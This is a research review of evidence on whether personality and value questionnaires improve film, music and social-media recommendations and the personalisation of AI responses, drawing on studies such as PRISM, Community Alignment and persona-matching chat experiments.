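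Only agreeableness showed a significant difference in ratings. In eight of its 102 comparisons, highly agreeable users gave films 0.4 to 0.6 stars more than disagreeable users did, on a five-star scale. Those eight comparisons involved adventure, animation, children's, fantasy and romance films. Across all films, the difference was just 0.08 stars.

The overall gap of 0.08 stars matters little for choosing a film, since a habit of rating everything higher cancels out when one person compares two films. The gap of half a star for some children's films suggests that agreeable people like those films relatively more, which would be a trait-by-item interaction, though not necessarily a crossover. But that gap comes from comparing two extreme groups of 65 and 203 people, together about 15 per cent of the sample, whose agreeableness scores were at least four points apart. If the relation is linear,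 half a star over four points is an eighth of a star per point, which would rarely change which of two films someone likes better.

None of the 408 tests for the other four traits showed a significant difference, but this is weaker evidence of no difference than it might seem. Only 58 users counted as low in conscientiousness, each trait score came from a very short questionnaire, and correcting for 510 tests makes any one difference hard to detect.

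Traits were more strongly related to what people watched. Highly open users devoted four percentage points more of their viewing to drama than less open users did, and highly conscientious users devoted two points more to romance than the least conscientious did. The median user's viewing was 20 per cent drama and 5 per cent romance. Karumur and colleagues consider these effects substantial, and for romance, two points is enough to move someone from the median to the top quarter of users. But raising the estimate of someone's drama viewing from 18 films in 100 to 22 would do little to help a system choose which film to recommend.

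The links between personality and taste aren't very stable either. Fernández-Tobías and colleagues cite a study by Chausson in which people high in openness tended to prefer comedy and fantasy. On MovieLens, users high in openness watched slightly less fantasy than others. Both results could be right, because the studies measured taste differently and MovieLens users are probably keener on film than most people. But a developer who took the weight for openness from one study and used it in the other setting would have adjusted fantasy recommendations in the wrong direction.

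*Personality, User Preferences and Behavior in Recommender systems*, a longer paper on a sample of the same size from MovieLens, reports that traits also correlated with whether new users stayed and how active they were. These correlations could help a company forecast how many customers it will keep, which is a different problem from choosing what to show them.

### How many ratings replace the questionnaire

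Fernández-Tobías and colleagues ran the largest of these tests, on about five million Facebook likes from 159,551 people. The traits came from questionnaires of 20 to 336 items, so ten-item scales can't explain a weak result here. To test how much personality data helps as a person's record of likes grows, the researchers took people with at least 20 likes in a domain, hid their likes, and revealed them to the system one at a time. At each step the system recommended items, and the researchers checked these against other likes it had never seen. Their main measure was mean average precision, which is higher when the items a person liked appear near the top of the list.

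For people with no likes in the domain being tested, the methods that used personality performed 6 to 94 per cent better, depending on that domain and the method. The questionnaire alone doesn't account for the whole range, because some of the methods also used a person's likes in another domain. The method that did best for films roughly doubled precision, but it used the person's likes in music, so that person wasn't entirely new to the system.

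Once people had at least one like in the domain, adding personality to matrix factorisation no longer produced a significant improvement.

The variety of the recommendations changed in the same way. The researchers report a "spread" score, an entropy that is low when everyone gets the same items. Raising 2 to the power of the score gives the equivalent number of items recommended equally often. For example, recommending the same ten bestsellers to everybody scores 3.32, which converts to 10 items.

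| Domain | Most popular items, no likes | Questionnaire, no likes | 1–10 likes, no questionnaire | 1–10 likes and questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 10 | 38 | 78 | 77 |
| Films | 10 | 27 | 86 | 86 |
| Music | 10 | 27 | 117 | 116 |

The variety in the table gives an idea of how finely the system tells people apart, but it doesn't measure accuracy, since random recommendations would be more varied still. With five trait scores, the system could recommend different items to different people, though these were still only 9.5 to 20 per cent less popular than the bestsellers. With a few likes from each person, it told people apart much more finely, and the questionnaire then added nothing.

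In the largest test, a person's history predicted their preferences better than the questionnaire did after a single like. That number may differ elsewhere, because the researchers picked each person's "first" likes at random from a longer record. A real newcomer might start with the most famous films, which reveal less about taste. Hu and Pu found that combining personality scores with ratings helped, but their sample was far smaller and they used the older neighbour method. Both results would make sense if personality helps whenever rating data are scarce, either because the person is new or because the service has few users.

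These comparisons date from 2011 to 2016, and recommenders have since become better at learning from long histories, so the questionnaire probably adds even less for established users now. That improvement doesn't help with new users, who have no history to learn from.

Fernández-Tobías and colleagues also tried using personality less directly, to choose which items a new user should rate. A system can't learn much by asking about films the person has never seen, and trait scores helped it pick ones the person was likely to know. The questionnaire then helps the system collect more useful ratings instead of replacing them. But if the system just needs a few likes, it could also skip the traits and ask about well-known films.

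### Predicting personality from listening

*Just the Way You Are* (2021) predicted personality from music listening, rather than the reverse. Anderson and colleagues used 211 measures of mood, genre and habits to describe three months of listening by 5,808 Spotify users, 17.6 million songs in all. A model trained on these measures predicted the users' Big Five scores with what they call moderate to high accuracy. They argue that personality matters more for music than studies of self-reported taste had suggested.

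Personality may not predict listening as well as listening predicts personality. A correlation is the same in both directions, but the two tasks are very different. The model used 211 measures, drawn from about 3,000 songs per person, to estimate one score, whereas a recommender that relies on the questionnaire must use five scores to pick one song.

Suppose 100 listening measures each correlate .05 with openness and .02 with one another. By the formula for averaging over occasions, their total correlates .29 with openness. Openness still correlates only .05 with each measure, so guessing from openness whether someone is above average on one of them is right 51.6 per cent of the time. Predicting the next song is harder still, because the person's mood and surroundings also affect what they play.

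Personality scores inferred from listening also can't contain any information about the person that the listening data lacked, so a service that already has the data gains little by adding them. They might help a different service that has no record of the person, but the first service could instead share the person's music likes, which were part of the method that worked best for films.

### Values in music and social media feeds

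Values have a much shorter record in recommenders. Manolios, Hanjalic and Liem (2019), in *The Influence of Personal Values on Music Taste*, interviewed listeners about why they liked their music and traced the reasons back to personal values. Such interviews can show that people see a connection, but not that a value score would have predicted the music, because the listeners were explaining tastes they already had.

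*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a ranking system built on Schwartz's theory. A language model scores each post on X from 0 to 6 for each of the 19 values. The system multiplies each score by the user's weight for that value, which is between −1 and 1, and ranks posts by the total. For example, if a user's weights are 1 for tradition and 0.25 for personal security, a post that scores 3 on tradition alone gets 3 points. A post that scores 1 on tradition and 6 on personal security gets 2.5 and ranks lower. Taking the weights from a questionnaire assumes that people want to read posts expressing the values they hold.

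In the first experiment, 141 American users of X filled in the Portrait Values Questionnaire and then compared pairs of feeds. Both feeds used posts that X had selected for the user's For You feed, but one kept X's order and the other was ranked by a value the user had scored high on. Users correctly identified the feed with more content reflecting that value in 76.1 per cent of trials. All four answers were correct for 37 per cent of users, compared with the 6 per cent expected from guessing. The rate of correct answers was about 90 per cent for caring but 47 per cent for interpersonal conformity, which was no better than chance.

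In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Those who changed one slider later recognised their feed 72.6 per cent of the time, compared with 61.5 per cent for those who changed several. The lower rate is a problem for value profiles, since most people hold more than one value.

Neither experiment asked people which feed they preferred, so it is still unclear whether users like the re-ranked feeds better. A person can recognize that a feed contains more about tradition and still find it dull. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues say a longer study is needed to learn whether and when people would choose the re-ranked feeds.

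The most relevant result for inventories comes from 47 people who could move all 19 sliders. For each person, the researchers correlated the questionnaire scores with the slider settings across the values, and the average correlation was .39. That compares well with the correlations psychologists usually find. It probably overstates what the questionnaire reveals about the individual, though, because participants had just answered 57 questions about their values and the researchers had asked them to create the feed that best matched those values, not the one they would most enjoy.

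A subtler problem is that a correlation across one person's values can be high even if people don't differ. If nearly everyone ranks caring above dominance and wants more caring than dominance in the feed, each person's questionnaire scores will match their own sliders and nearly everyone else's. Researchers could check for this by correlating each person's sliders with a stranger's questionnaire. Only the amount by which the person's own questionnaire correlates more strongly could help with personalisation.

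The order of posts in the feeds people built was almost unrelated to X's order (average rank correlation .06). Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) followed up on this mismatch in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. Stanford HAI's *Your For You Algorithm Disagrees with You* explains that X ranks posts by how likely the user is to engage with them, giving particular weight to replies, and that the resulting content conflicts with users' stated values.

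This complicates the finding that behavioural history outperforms questionnaires. A record of behaviour predicts more of the same behaviour very well, including angry replies on X. But someone who keeps replying to posts they hate may prefer to see fewer of them. The problem is partly what the record contains. A record of posts that people said they were glad to have seen would not have this problem, and it would still be more specific than a value score.

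*Alexandria* (Kolluri, Su and colleagues, 2026) let users choose from 78 values, which came from six other collections rather than Schwartz's theory. Some are specific to social media. In an experiment with 257 people, users could express what they wanted more precisely with all 78 values than with those from a single value system. Users picked the values themselves, so the experiment did not test whether a questionnaire could predict their preferences. But if people use the extra options when they have them, a standard set of broad values probably misses some of what they want from a feed.

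### From films to AI responses

Thousands of people can rate the same film, but usually only one person reads a given AI response. Neither kind of collaborative filtering works directly on such a response, because no one else has rated it. The system has to describe the response by recurring features, such as length, warmth or the values it expresses, and learn how people with different trait scores feel about those features. Film genres are features of this kind, and the differences between MovieLens users with high and low trait scores were mostly small at the genre level.

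The features also have to be noticeable to users. Poole and Jahanbakhsh asked 51 people to rate how strongly AI responses expressed particular values on a six-point scale. The values the system had tried to emphasise scored 4.62, against 4.44 in ordinary responses. The difference was statistically significant, but an accurate value profile can't matter much to users if the resulting responses look nearly the same to them. The system used prompting alone, and stronger methods of steering a model might produce a more visible difference.

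An AI system also has an advantage over a recommender because it can write for an unusual taste as easily as for a common one. A recommender can only reorder what exists, so if a user's feed contains no posts about achievement, giving achievement more weight won't add any. Knowing someone's taste may therefore be more useful for an assistant than for a feed, whether that knowledge comes from a questionnaire or elsewhere.

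The general cold-start result should carry over, since any record of a person's choices can supply information that the questionnaire would otherwise provide. It could well take more choices to replace the questionnaire, though. A single like for a film is informative because many other people liked the same film, and the system has a record of what else they liked. A thumbs-up on an AI response lacks that shared record, and it may be a reaction to the facts, the tone or the length. But unlike a new film viewer with no likes, a new user of an assistant has already given the system some information by writing a request, and can say in it what kind of answer they want.

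## What rating data reveal about individual preferences between AI responses

Several research groups have collected thousands of people's judgements of AI responses and recorded who made each one. A researcher can hide some of a person's judgements and test which kinds of information about that person predict them best. None of the large datasets of preferences between AI responses appears to include Big Five or Schwartz scores, so researchers can't use them to test inventories directly. The datasets do show how well other information predicts a person's preferences, which provides a baseline for inventories, and roughly how much individual taste there is to predict.

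### Measuring what a description of a rater is worth

Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) make the most careful comparison in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*. They gave a language model either no information about a rater, the rater's demographics, examples of the rater's past ratings, or a value profile, which is another model's written description of the values behind those ratings.

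1. The researchers divide each rater's judgements into two parts, one to learn about the rater from and one to predict.
2. A large language model reads the first part and writes the value profile.
3. They train a smaller model to predict the second part from the profile, and train a separate copy on the same judgements without any information about the rater. They do the same for demographics and for examples.
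4. They test every copy on new raters and compare the losses.

The loss for one judgement is −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the answer the rater chose. Usable information is the average loss without the description minus the average loss with it. If raters choose between two answers and the model without the description always gives each 50 per cent, its loss is 1 bit per judgement, using base-2 logarithms. With the description, the model gives 60 per cent to one answer and is right 60 per cent of the time. Its loss is 0.74 bits when it is right and 1.32 when it is wrong, which averages 0.97, so the description provides 0.03 bits of usable information. The measure penalises confident mistakes, and it can be negative if the description misleads the model.

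| Dataset | What raters judged | Raters | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | Survey questions on US issues | 10,000 | 731,000 |
| ValuePrism | Whether actions are moral | 4,500 | 199,000 |
| DICES | Toxicity | 160 | 65,000 |
| Hatespeech-Kumar | Hate speech | 864 | 37,000 |
| PRISM | Which of two AI responses is better | 1,400 | 8,000 |
| Habermas-Likert | Opinions on UK issues | 259 | 3,100 |

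The ordering was fairly consistent in the four larger datasets. Examples of past ratings contained the most usable information, followed by written profiles and then demographics. The profiles kept more than 70 per cent of the usable information in the examples they came from. Demographics generally added little, with one exception: in OpinionQA they beat the profiles, because political affiliation is a very good predictor of political opinions. (ValuePrism has no demographics, and its "raters" are values, rights and duties that the researchers treated as people, so only three of the four larger datasets concern human disagreement.)

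The model inferred these profiles from the person's ratings on the same task, not from a questionnaire, so the result doesn't show that value questionnaires predict ratings. The profiles are also specific to the task. Typical phrases for the toxicity data are "High tolerance for offensive language" and "Narrow definition of toxicity". Unlike a score for benevolence or agreeableness, a profile this specific meets Ajzen and Fishbein's principle of compatibility.

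More encouragingly for inventories, a coarse description of a person can sometimes be enough. When Sorensen and colleagues sorted raters into two groups, each with one shared profile, they kept 60 per cent of the usable information for toxicity and 51 per cent for US opinions. Eight groups did about as well as individual profiles for these tasks, but much less well for hate speech and moral judgements. So a few numbers per person can capture much of the predictable disagreement on some tasks, but only if they measure the right thing, such as sensitivity to offensive language.

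PRISM is the only one of the six datasets in which people chose between AI responses, and its results were noisy. From each conversation, Sorensen and colleagues used one comparison, between the person's highest-rated response and the runner-up. Most people had about six conversations, which left the model with two to four examples to learn from. The researchers base their conclusions on the larger datasets, so the evidence for the ordering is good for opinions and toxicity but only suggestive for preferences between responses.

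### What PRISM and Community Alignment asked people

PRISM has become the standard dataset for this question. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Participants first filled in a survey about their demographics and use of AI. They also wrote instructions for how an AI should behave, described their values in a few sentences, and used sliders to rate the importance of attributes such as factuality, creativity and safety. Each then held about six conversations: two on anything they liked, two about their values and two about something controversial. Up to four of 21 language models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer from "Terrible" to "Perfect", stored as a score from 1 to 100.

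Two features of PRISM limit what it can show. The researchers told the models to keep answers to 50 words or fewer, so the data can't show who prefers long reports and who prefers one-line answers. Participants also wrote their own messages, so no two participants judged the same responses.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) points to a third problem, which is that the responses may be too alike. The researchers showed 15,000 people in five countries responses written to express opposite values, such as religious tradition and secular reasoning. People's choices varied widely within every country. But when the researchers sampled sets of four ordinary responses from a model, 60 to 80 per cent of the sets contained nothing on the traditional side, or nothing that stressed economic and physical security. In the preference equation, x(A) −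 x(B) is then close to zero for that feature, so even a strong trait-by-response interaction would not show up in the ratings.

Some of the variation in that survey must be chance. Each person saw 20 of the 60 prompts. About 70 per cent of the prompts concerned the two main value dimensions, so if the two had equal shares, a person's score on each came from about seven choices. If everyone picked at random among the traditional, balanced and secular responses, scored 0, 0.5 and 1, about two-thirds of people would score between roughly 0.35 and 0.65. Scores near the extremes are better evidence of real differences.

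Zhang and colleagues built the Community Alignment dataset to fix the problem. They asked a model to write several responses at once that "represent diverse values", and had people choose the best of four. The dataset contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people, with a median of 26 conversations per person, compared with six in PRISM. At least ten people judged the same responses for 2,582 of the prompts. People explained their choice in 44 per cent of comparisons.

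PRISM's survey doesn't include a Big Five or Schwartz questionnaire, and Zhang and colleagues don't list either among the features of Community Alignment. The closest dataset is *Value Portrait* (2025), which treats participants' scores on the Portrait Values Questionnaire as their true values. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) describes the dataset as 104 queries from chatbot logs and advice forums, each with five candidate responses. Participants rated how similar each response was to their own thinking, and the researchers labelled a response with a Schwartz value or Big Five trait if its ratings correlated at least .30 with participants' scores on that value or trait.

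People with certain scores are more likely to feel that some responses sound like them. But they may not want an assistant that sounds like them, and a correlation for one response could come from a habit of giving high ratings. The .30 figure was also a selection rule, so it is weak evidence of how strong the typical correlation is. Comparing each person's ratings of the five responses to one query would be more informative, and asking which response they would rather receive would be better still.

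### How much of a preference belongs to the person

Even without inventory scores, PRISM's ratings can be used to estimate how much stable individual taste they contain. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 29,347 first responses, comparing those that answered the same message. They computed 12 features from each text, including length, lists and refusal language, and estimated how much the weight on each feature varied from person to person.

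People differed most in how they weighted length. On a scale where a person's ratings within a conversation have a standard deviation of 1, a response one standard deviation longer than its rivals scored 0.23 higher on average. The size of this effect varied across people, with a standard deviation of 0.17. If the effect is normally distributed, about 9 per cent of people prefer the shorter response, other things being equal.

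Differences between people in the weight they give to length account for roughly 3 per cent (0.17 squared) of the variation in ratings within a conversation. Adding the next four features (refusals, coherence, density of information, and lists) brings the total to about 7 per cent, if the features are unrelated. For most features, the weight varied at least as much between conversations by the same person as between people. These estimates depend on the statistical model, and a second method with fewer assumptions couldn't rule out that people don't differ in the weight they give to length.

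Identifying the 9 per cent is also very hard. When Chen and colleagues estimated each person's weights separately from two halves of that person's conversations, the estimates correlated only .02 on average. A low correlation doesn't mean the differences are absent, because in simulated data with personal differences as large as the fitted ones, the correlation for the length weight was still only .04. By the standard formula for lengthening a test, if three conversations give a correlation of .04, reaching .5 would take about 65 conversations.

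A questionnaire could in principle avoid this problem, because a developer can estimate the table W from everyone's choices at once. Chen and colleagues tried this with the information PRISM does have. Their baseline, which used no information about the person, ordered 65.8 per cent of held-out pairs correctly.

| What they added to the baseline | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 |
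| Importance sliders, combined with text features | −0.23 |
| The person's feature weights, from their other conversations | −0.02 |
| The person's own description of what they want from an AI | +0.06 |
| The person's liking for particular models | +0.13 |
| Requests for shorter or longer answers and similar comments | +0.13 |
| A better general model with no personal information | +1.11 |

Only the result for requests and comments was clearly above zero, at about one more correct pair in 770. The sliders are about AI responses, so although they aren't an inventory, they should be more closely related to what people want from those responses than the Big Five is. It would be somewhat surprising if broad traits did much better on the same data.

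The poor results on PRISM could still be due to its short records and similar responses. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, ran a related test on Community Alignment, which was meant to avoid both problems. The test covered 200 people with a median of 225 preference pairs each, and split each person's weights into a shared part and a personal part. The shared part raised accuracy from 64 to 67 per cent. Removing the personal part changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points on average, and the personal part brought no gain even for people with at least 250 pairs.

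Eldagla and colleagues tested whether their method could detect personal tastes. For invented users with strong, differing tastes, predictions were 40 percentage points more accurate with a user's own weights than with someone else's. On the real data, the difference was about zero. They also planted two groups with opposed tastes in the PRISM responses, and accuracy rose from 54 to 83 per cent with the same number of ratings per person. The planted tastes were strong, so the method could still miss weaker ones. It could also miss tastes that its representation of the text doesn't capture.

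Length was the strongest feature in PRISM, but in Community Alignment the longer response won only 50.8 per cent of the time. A weight learned in one setting, whether for one person or for everyone, may not carry over to another.

In a third test, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) invited 530 PRISM participants back after two years to compare four models without knowing which was which. One model had been trained on everyone's PRISM ratings, and another had also learned a separate adjustment for each person. On a 100-point scale, participants rated the first 4.3 points above a generic model and the second 5.8 points above it, so about three-quarters of the benefit came without any individual adjustment. The remaining 1.5 points were statistically significant and are the best evidence here that old ratings can improve new responses for a particular person. But no participant rated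 a model adjusted to someone else, so part of the 1.5 points may come from the training method.

### Placing a new user from a few choices

Personalised reward models (systems that predict how much a particular user will like a response) give each user a set of coordinates, much as an inventory does, but learn what the coordinates mean from choices. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, by Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), the predicted liking is

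u(i,j) = λ₁(i)·φ₁(j) + λ₂(i)·φ₂(j) + ... 

Each φ is a score that a neural network gives the response, and each λ is the user's weight on that score. The system first learns the φ scores from many users' choices. For a new user, it keeps the scoring fixed and estimates only the λs, which takes far less data. It shows the user a pair of responses, updates the weights, and then picks the next pair where its prediction is most uncertain. Fifteen choices between pairs selected this way worked as well as more than 40 between random pairs. Shenfeld and colleagues estimate that 10 to 20 choices are needed, which probably takes about as long as a 57-item value questionnaire, since the user has to read two responses each time.

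Using more than about six coordinates brought little further improvement, so the description is roughly as short as a Big Five profile, but its axes are quite different. A language model given high- and low-scoring responses labelled some of them "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness". Unlike a position on extraversion, which has to be translated using W, a position on one of these axes applies directly to a response. However, learned coordinates don't help with a new user, because the user must make choices first.

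Shenfeld and colleagues tested their method mostly on simulated users, whose tastes were simpler than real people's. In one dataset, each simulated user had exactly two preferences from a list of seven attributes. The PRISM results also used preferences generated by a language model, because the method needs several people to judge the same responses. In the one test with real people, 28 volunteers each made 15 choices and then preferred the personalised response to GPT-4o's default in 67 per cent of comparisons (95 per cent interval 57 to 77).

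That sounds much better than anything found in PRISM, but a comparison with a default can't separate personal taste from preferences most volunteers share. If most volunteers liked more detail, the system would beat the default by giving everyone more detail, without learning how they differ. The study didn't compare each volunteer's response with one written for another volunteer. Eldagla and colleagues included that kind of control and found no difference on real data. They also fitted weights for 60 new users from 5 to 50 pairs, and never did better than by treating the new user as average. With five pairs, accuracy fell by 1.2 percentage points.

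High accuracy figures for personalised reward models can also result from coding errors. Eldagla and colleagues found that the released code for an earlier system, LoRe, formatted the preferred response as plain text and the rejected one as a list with brackets and quotation marks, so the model could identify the preferred response from the punctuation. After they corrected this, accuracy fell from about 98 to 59 per cent, no better than that of a model without personalisation.

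### Digital twins built from interviews and surveys

Other studies give a language model much more information about a person and ask it to answer new questions as that person would. Park and colleagues did this with interviews in 2024. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) explains that they divided the model's accuracy by how consistently participants repeated their own answers two weeks later, so a model that is right 60 per cent of the time about people who repeat 80 per cent of their answers scores 0.75. On the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey, models scored 0.74 with demographics alone, 0.83 with interviews, and 0.86 with both interviews and survey answers. The score was 0.80 for answers to a Big Five inventory but 0.66 for economic games, in which people make choices instead of describing themselves.

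*Twin-2K-500* (2025) made larger tests of this kind possible. More than 2,000 Americans answered over 500 questions, 279 of them from personality tests, in four waves. The "digital twins" built from these answers were 87 per cent as accurate as people were when repeating their own answers.

Later work made this result look less impressive. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested the twins on new outcomes and found an accuracy of 0.748 when they were given everything known about the person, 0.746 when they were given only demographics, and 0.629 for random answers. The full information did improve the correlation between the twins' answers and people's answers. This correlation is more relevant to personalisation because it is high only if the twins differ from one another as the people do, whereas a twin can be accurate by always giving the typical answer. But *Answering the persona,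 not the person* (2026) reports that the average correlation was only 0.20. By the formula given earlier, a correlation of that size correctly predicts whether someone is above or below average 56 per cent of the time.

*Answering the persona, not the person* also describes an analysis by Florès in which adding 500 of a person's own answers to their demographics did not improve accuracy, which was 0.757 with the answers and 0.765 without them. The twins' answers were easier to predict from a few profile variables than the real people's were, so the models seem to rely too heavily on the profile. A system that wrote gushing replies to someone because they scored high in agreeableness would be making the same mistake.

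The full information, which included the personality answers, didn't raise accuracy. But these results don't isolate personality scores, and the outcomes weren't preferences between AI responses. Sorensen and colleagues got a clear benefit from far fewer ratings, probably because the ratings came from the same task and they trained the predictor to use the ratings instead of just prompting it.

### Asking people what they want

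An alternative to an inventory is to ask people directly what they want, but the results depend a lot on the question. PRISM's importance sliders ask about broad qualities, and most people say factuality and helpfulness are very important. Chen and colleagues found that people who gave a quality high priority gave higher ratings to models that other participants perceived as strong on that quality, but did not give noticeably more weight to text features meant to represent it. The slider answers are therefore related to people's ratings, but developers can't learn from them how to write a response.

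Concrete requests were more useful. PRISM participants wrote comments after each conversation, and those who had asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight. The average person rated a response one standard deviation longer 5.6 points higher out of 100. For someone who had asked for shorter answers every time, the estimate implies a rating about half a point lower, which is close to indifference. If only requests from earlier conversations are counted, it implies a rating about 2 points higher. Even people who keep asking for brevity may therefore prefer a somewhat longer answer, at least when the typical answer is only about 57 words.

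Results for longer self-descriptions are mixed. *Drift* (2025) reports that GPT-4-turbo predicted individual choices in PRISM with about 57 per cent accuracy when given participants' self-descriptions and stated preferences. Chen and colleagues' general model reached 65.8 per cent without any information about the person, though on a different selection of pairs. In Shenfeld and colleagues' tests, responses that followed participants' own written instructions beat ordinary ones 62 per cent of the time, but a language model judged them.

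Personalised prompts did less well with real people in PRISM-X. Kirk and colleagues put either demographics or a written summary of the person's preferences into the prompt. Participants picked the resulting first response in 17.7 per cent of trials, against 22.0 per cent for the generic model. Kirk and colleagues attribute much of the difference to shorter responses, and they used fairly small models with prompts they hadn't optimised. Current models would probably follow such a summary better. The summary did better than demographics alone, with an average rating of 59 against 52.

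None of these studies asked new users a question such as "Do you want short or detailed answers?" and then checked the reply against their later choices. The closest is LiteraryTaste, by Chen and colleagues, in which 60 readers stated their reading preferences and then chose between 100 pairs of creative texts. The stated preferences were of limited use in modelling the choices. Taste in fiction may be harder to put into words than a wish for shorter emails, so it would be worth running a test with everyday requests and including an inventory for comparison.

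PRISM-X participants rated the acceptability of different ways to learn their preferences. Methods that use people's stated preferences or ratings averaged 74 out of 100, while methods that infer preferences without asking averaged 53. Using psychological characteristics was among the least acceptable. Participants might object less to a questionnaire they had chosen to fill in than to a system that inferred their personality from their chats.

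## Experiments with assistants that match the user's personality

Experiments can test matching in ways the rating datasets can't, because researchers can choose the assistant's personality as well as measure people's traits. Most test the similarity-attraction hypothesis, that people like others who resemble them. In early studies by Nass and colleagues, dominant people were more attracted to a computer with dominant scripted messages, submissive people were more attracted to one with submissive messages, and extraverted people preferred an extraverted synthetic voice. But Isbister and Nass found that people tended to like an on-screen character better when its personality complemented theirs rather than matched it.

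### Anxious and extraverted personas

*Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits* (Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with about 100 people each. Every participant had two short text chats with a language model, which played a different persona (a character described in its prompt) in each. Participants then rated both personas from −2 to +2 on six statements, such as "I enjoyed our conversation" and "I felt that we are similar", and the average of the six ratings is the affiliation score.

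In the first experiment, GPT-4 played an anxious friend and a calm one. The 89 people in the analysis preferred the calm persona, giving it an average score of 0.61, against −0.20 for the anxious one (d = 0.62, the average difference divided by the standard deviation of people's differences). More anxious participants liked the anxious persona better than other participants did (correlation .30), but anxiety had no clear relation to liking the calm persona (−.10).

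The second experiment used an extraverted and an introverted persona. Among 97 people, extraversion correlated .28 with liking the extraverted persona and .02 with liking the introverted one. The average scores, 0.55 and 0.36, did not differ significantly.

The correlation between the trait and the difference between a person's two ratings is the useful number for choosing a persona. In the second experiment it was .21. For the first, the paper reports .22 with a p-value of .009 (the probability of a correlation at least this strong by chance alone), but the two are inconsistent. With 89 people, a correlation of .22 has a p-value of about .04, and a p-value of .009 requires a correlation of about .28. The effect size printed beside them, d = 0.57, converts to a correlation of .27. The .22 is therefore probably a misprint for a slightly higher correlation.

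Even at .27, hardly anyone should get the anxious persona. People preferred the calm persona by an average of 0.62 standard deviations, so the best guess changes only for those more than about 0.62/.27 = 2.3 standard deviations above average in anxiety. That is about 1 per cent of people if scores follow a bell curve, though the real scores were skewed, so the true share could be somewhat higher. The extraversion result is more promising because the two personas were almost equally popular. The best guess changes at 0.7 standard deviations below average extraversion, and a quarter of people score lower than that. Choosing by trait score would raise the share of people who get the persona they like better from about 56 to about 58 per cent.

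There are reasons to be cautious about both results. Participants filled in the trait questionnaires after the chats, so the conversations may have influenced their answers. Two of the six statements are about whether the persona seemed similar or different, so they measure whether people noticed the match rather than whether they enjoyed it. Participants were also judging whether they would get along with the AI if it were a real person, which is unlike most uses of an assistant.

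A further problem with the prompts for the first experiment is that eight of the 20 statements describing each persona are reversed. For example, the calm persona's prompt includes "I often lack self-confidence", while the anxious persona's has "sometimes" instead of "often". The prompts appear in the supplement to an earlier version of the paper, Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues' *Affiliation in human-AI interactions based on shared psychological traits*. The model still wrote in very different tones, with far more negative messages from the anxious persona. But these errors may be one reason why liking for the calm persona was unrelated to participants' anxiety. Castiello and colleagues suggest another reason, that calm and introversion are hard to convey in a short chat.

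### A mirror and its inverse

The third experiment is the strongest of the three. The researchers preregistered it, recording the hypothesis and analysis before collecting data. This time 100 people filled in the 44-item Big Five Inventory first. GPT-4.1 then played a "mirror" persona with the participant's own five scores and an "inverse" persona with the sign of each score reversed. On the scale from −2 to +2, someone with 2 for openness and −1 for agreeableness would meet an inverse with −2 and 1.

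Participants preferred the assistant that matched their own personality (d = 0.57), and 64 per cent gave it the higher score. The ratings that favoured it included willingness to chat again, so participants did more than notice the resemblance. Castiello and colleagues conclude that people feel closer to an AI that shares their psychology.

Most people, whatever their own personality, would rather not chat with an assistant whose traits are the inverse of a typical person's. In Rahman and Desai's sample of 150 Americans, the average scores on a scale from 1 to 5 were 4.1 for openness, 3.7 for conscientiousness, 2.6 for extraversion, 4.0 for agreeableness and 3.5 for emotional stability. Inverting them gives an assistant with 2.0 for agreeableness, 2.3 for conscientiousness and 2.5 for emotional stability. In the prompt that Castiello and colleagues used, low agreeableness means "skeptical,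 critical, or blunt language", low conscientiousness means being "sometimes careless", and high neuroticism (low emotional stability) means sounding anxious.

The preference equation shows how the two explanations get mixed up. Let m be a person's profile, counted from the middle of the scale. The mirror expresses m and the inverse expresses −m, so the mirror's advantage for that person is

u(mirror) − u(inverse) = 2·b·m + 2·m·W·m + error

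The first term, a main effect, is positive for everyone whose own profile leans towards the traits that people generally like in a chat partner, such as warmth. The second term, the interaction, is positive for everyone if people like assistants that resemble them. In a sample of mostly agreeable, stable people, both terms favour the matching assistant, so the average difference of 0.57 could come from either or both.

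The main effect could easily be large enough to produce the whole result. The mirror's messages were positive much more often than the inverse's (d = 1.0) and negative less often (d = 0.74). In the first experiment, the calm persona led the anxious one by d = 0.62 in a comparison that did not involve matching.

Castiello and colleagues also treat the more positive messages that participants wrote to the persona that mirrored them as a sign of preference. But in the first experiment, people wrote more positively to the calm persona regardless of their own anxiety. Participants seem to follow the tone of the message they are answering.

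Agreeable people favoured the mirror most, as did extraverted people in a reduced version of the analysis, and no trait predicted favouring the inverse. Warmth would explain the result for agreeableness, since an agreeable person has a warm mirror and a blunt inverse. If people simply preferred a matching personality, very disagreeable people should also have strongly favoured the mirror. Neuroticism fits the warmth explanation less well. Neurotic people have anxious mirrors, so they should have favoured the mirror less, but they favoured it slightly more, though not significantly.

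A second preregistered result was that the mirror's advantage grew with the distance between the two personas (p = .045), which is greatest for people with extreme scores. The mirror's ratings rose with distance (correlation .28), while the inverse's hardly changed (−.04). If people simply disliked an AI that differs from them, the inverse's ratings should have fallen with distance and the mirror's should have stayed level, since the mirror matches everybody perfectly. One possible explanation is that people with extreme scores mostly had extremely pleasant mirrors. Another is that an extreme personality is easier to recognise in replies of two or three sentences. The data are public, so someone could enter the five traits and the distance into one regression and see which of them still predicts the mirror's advantage.

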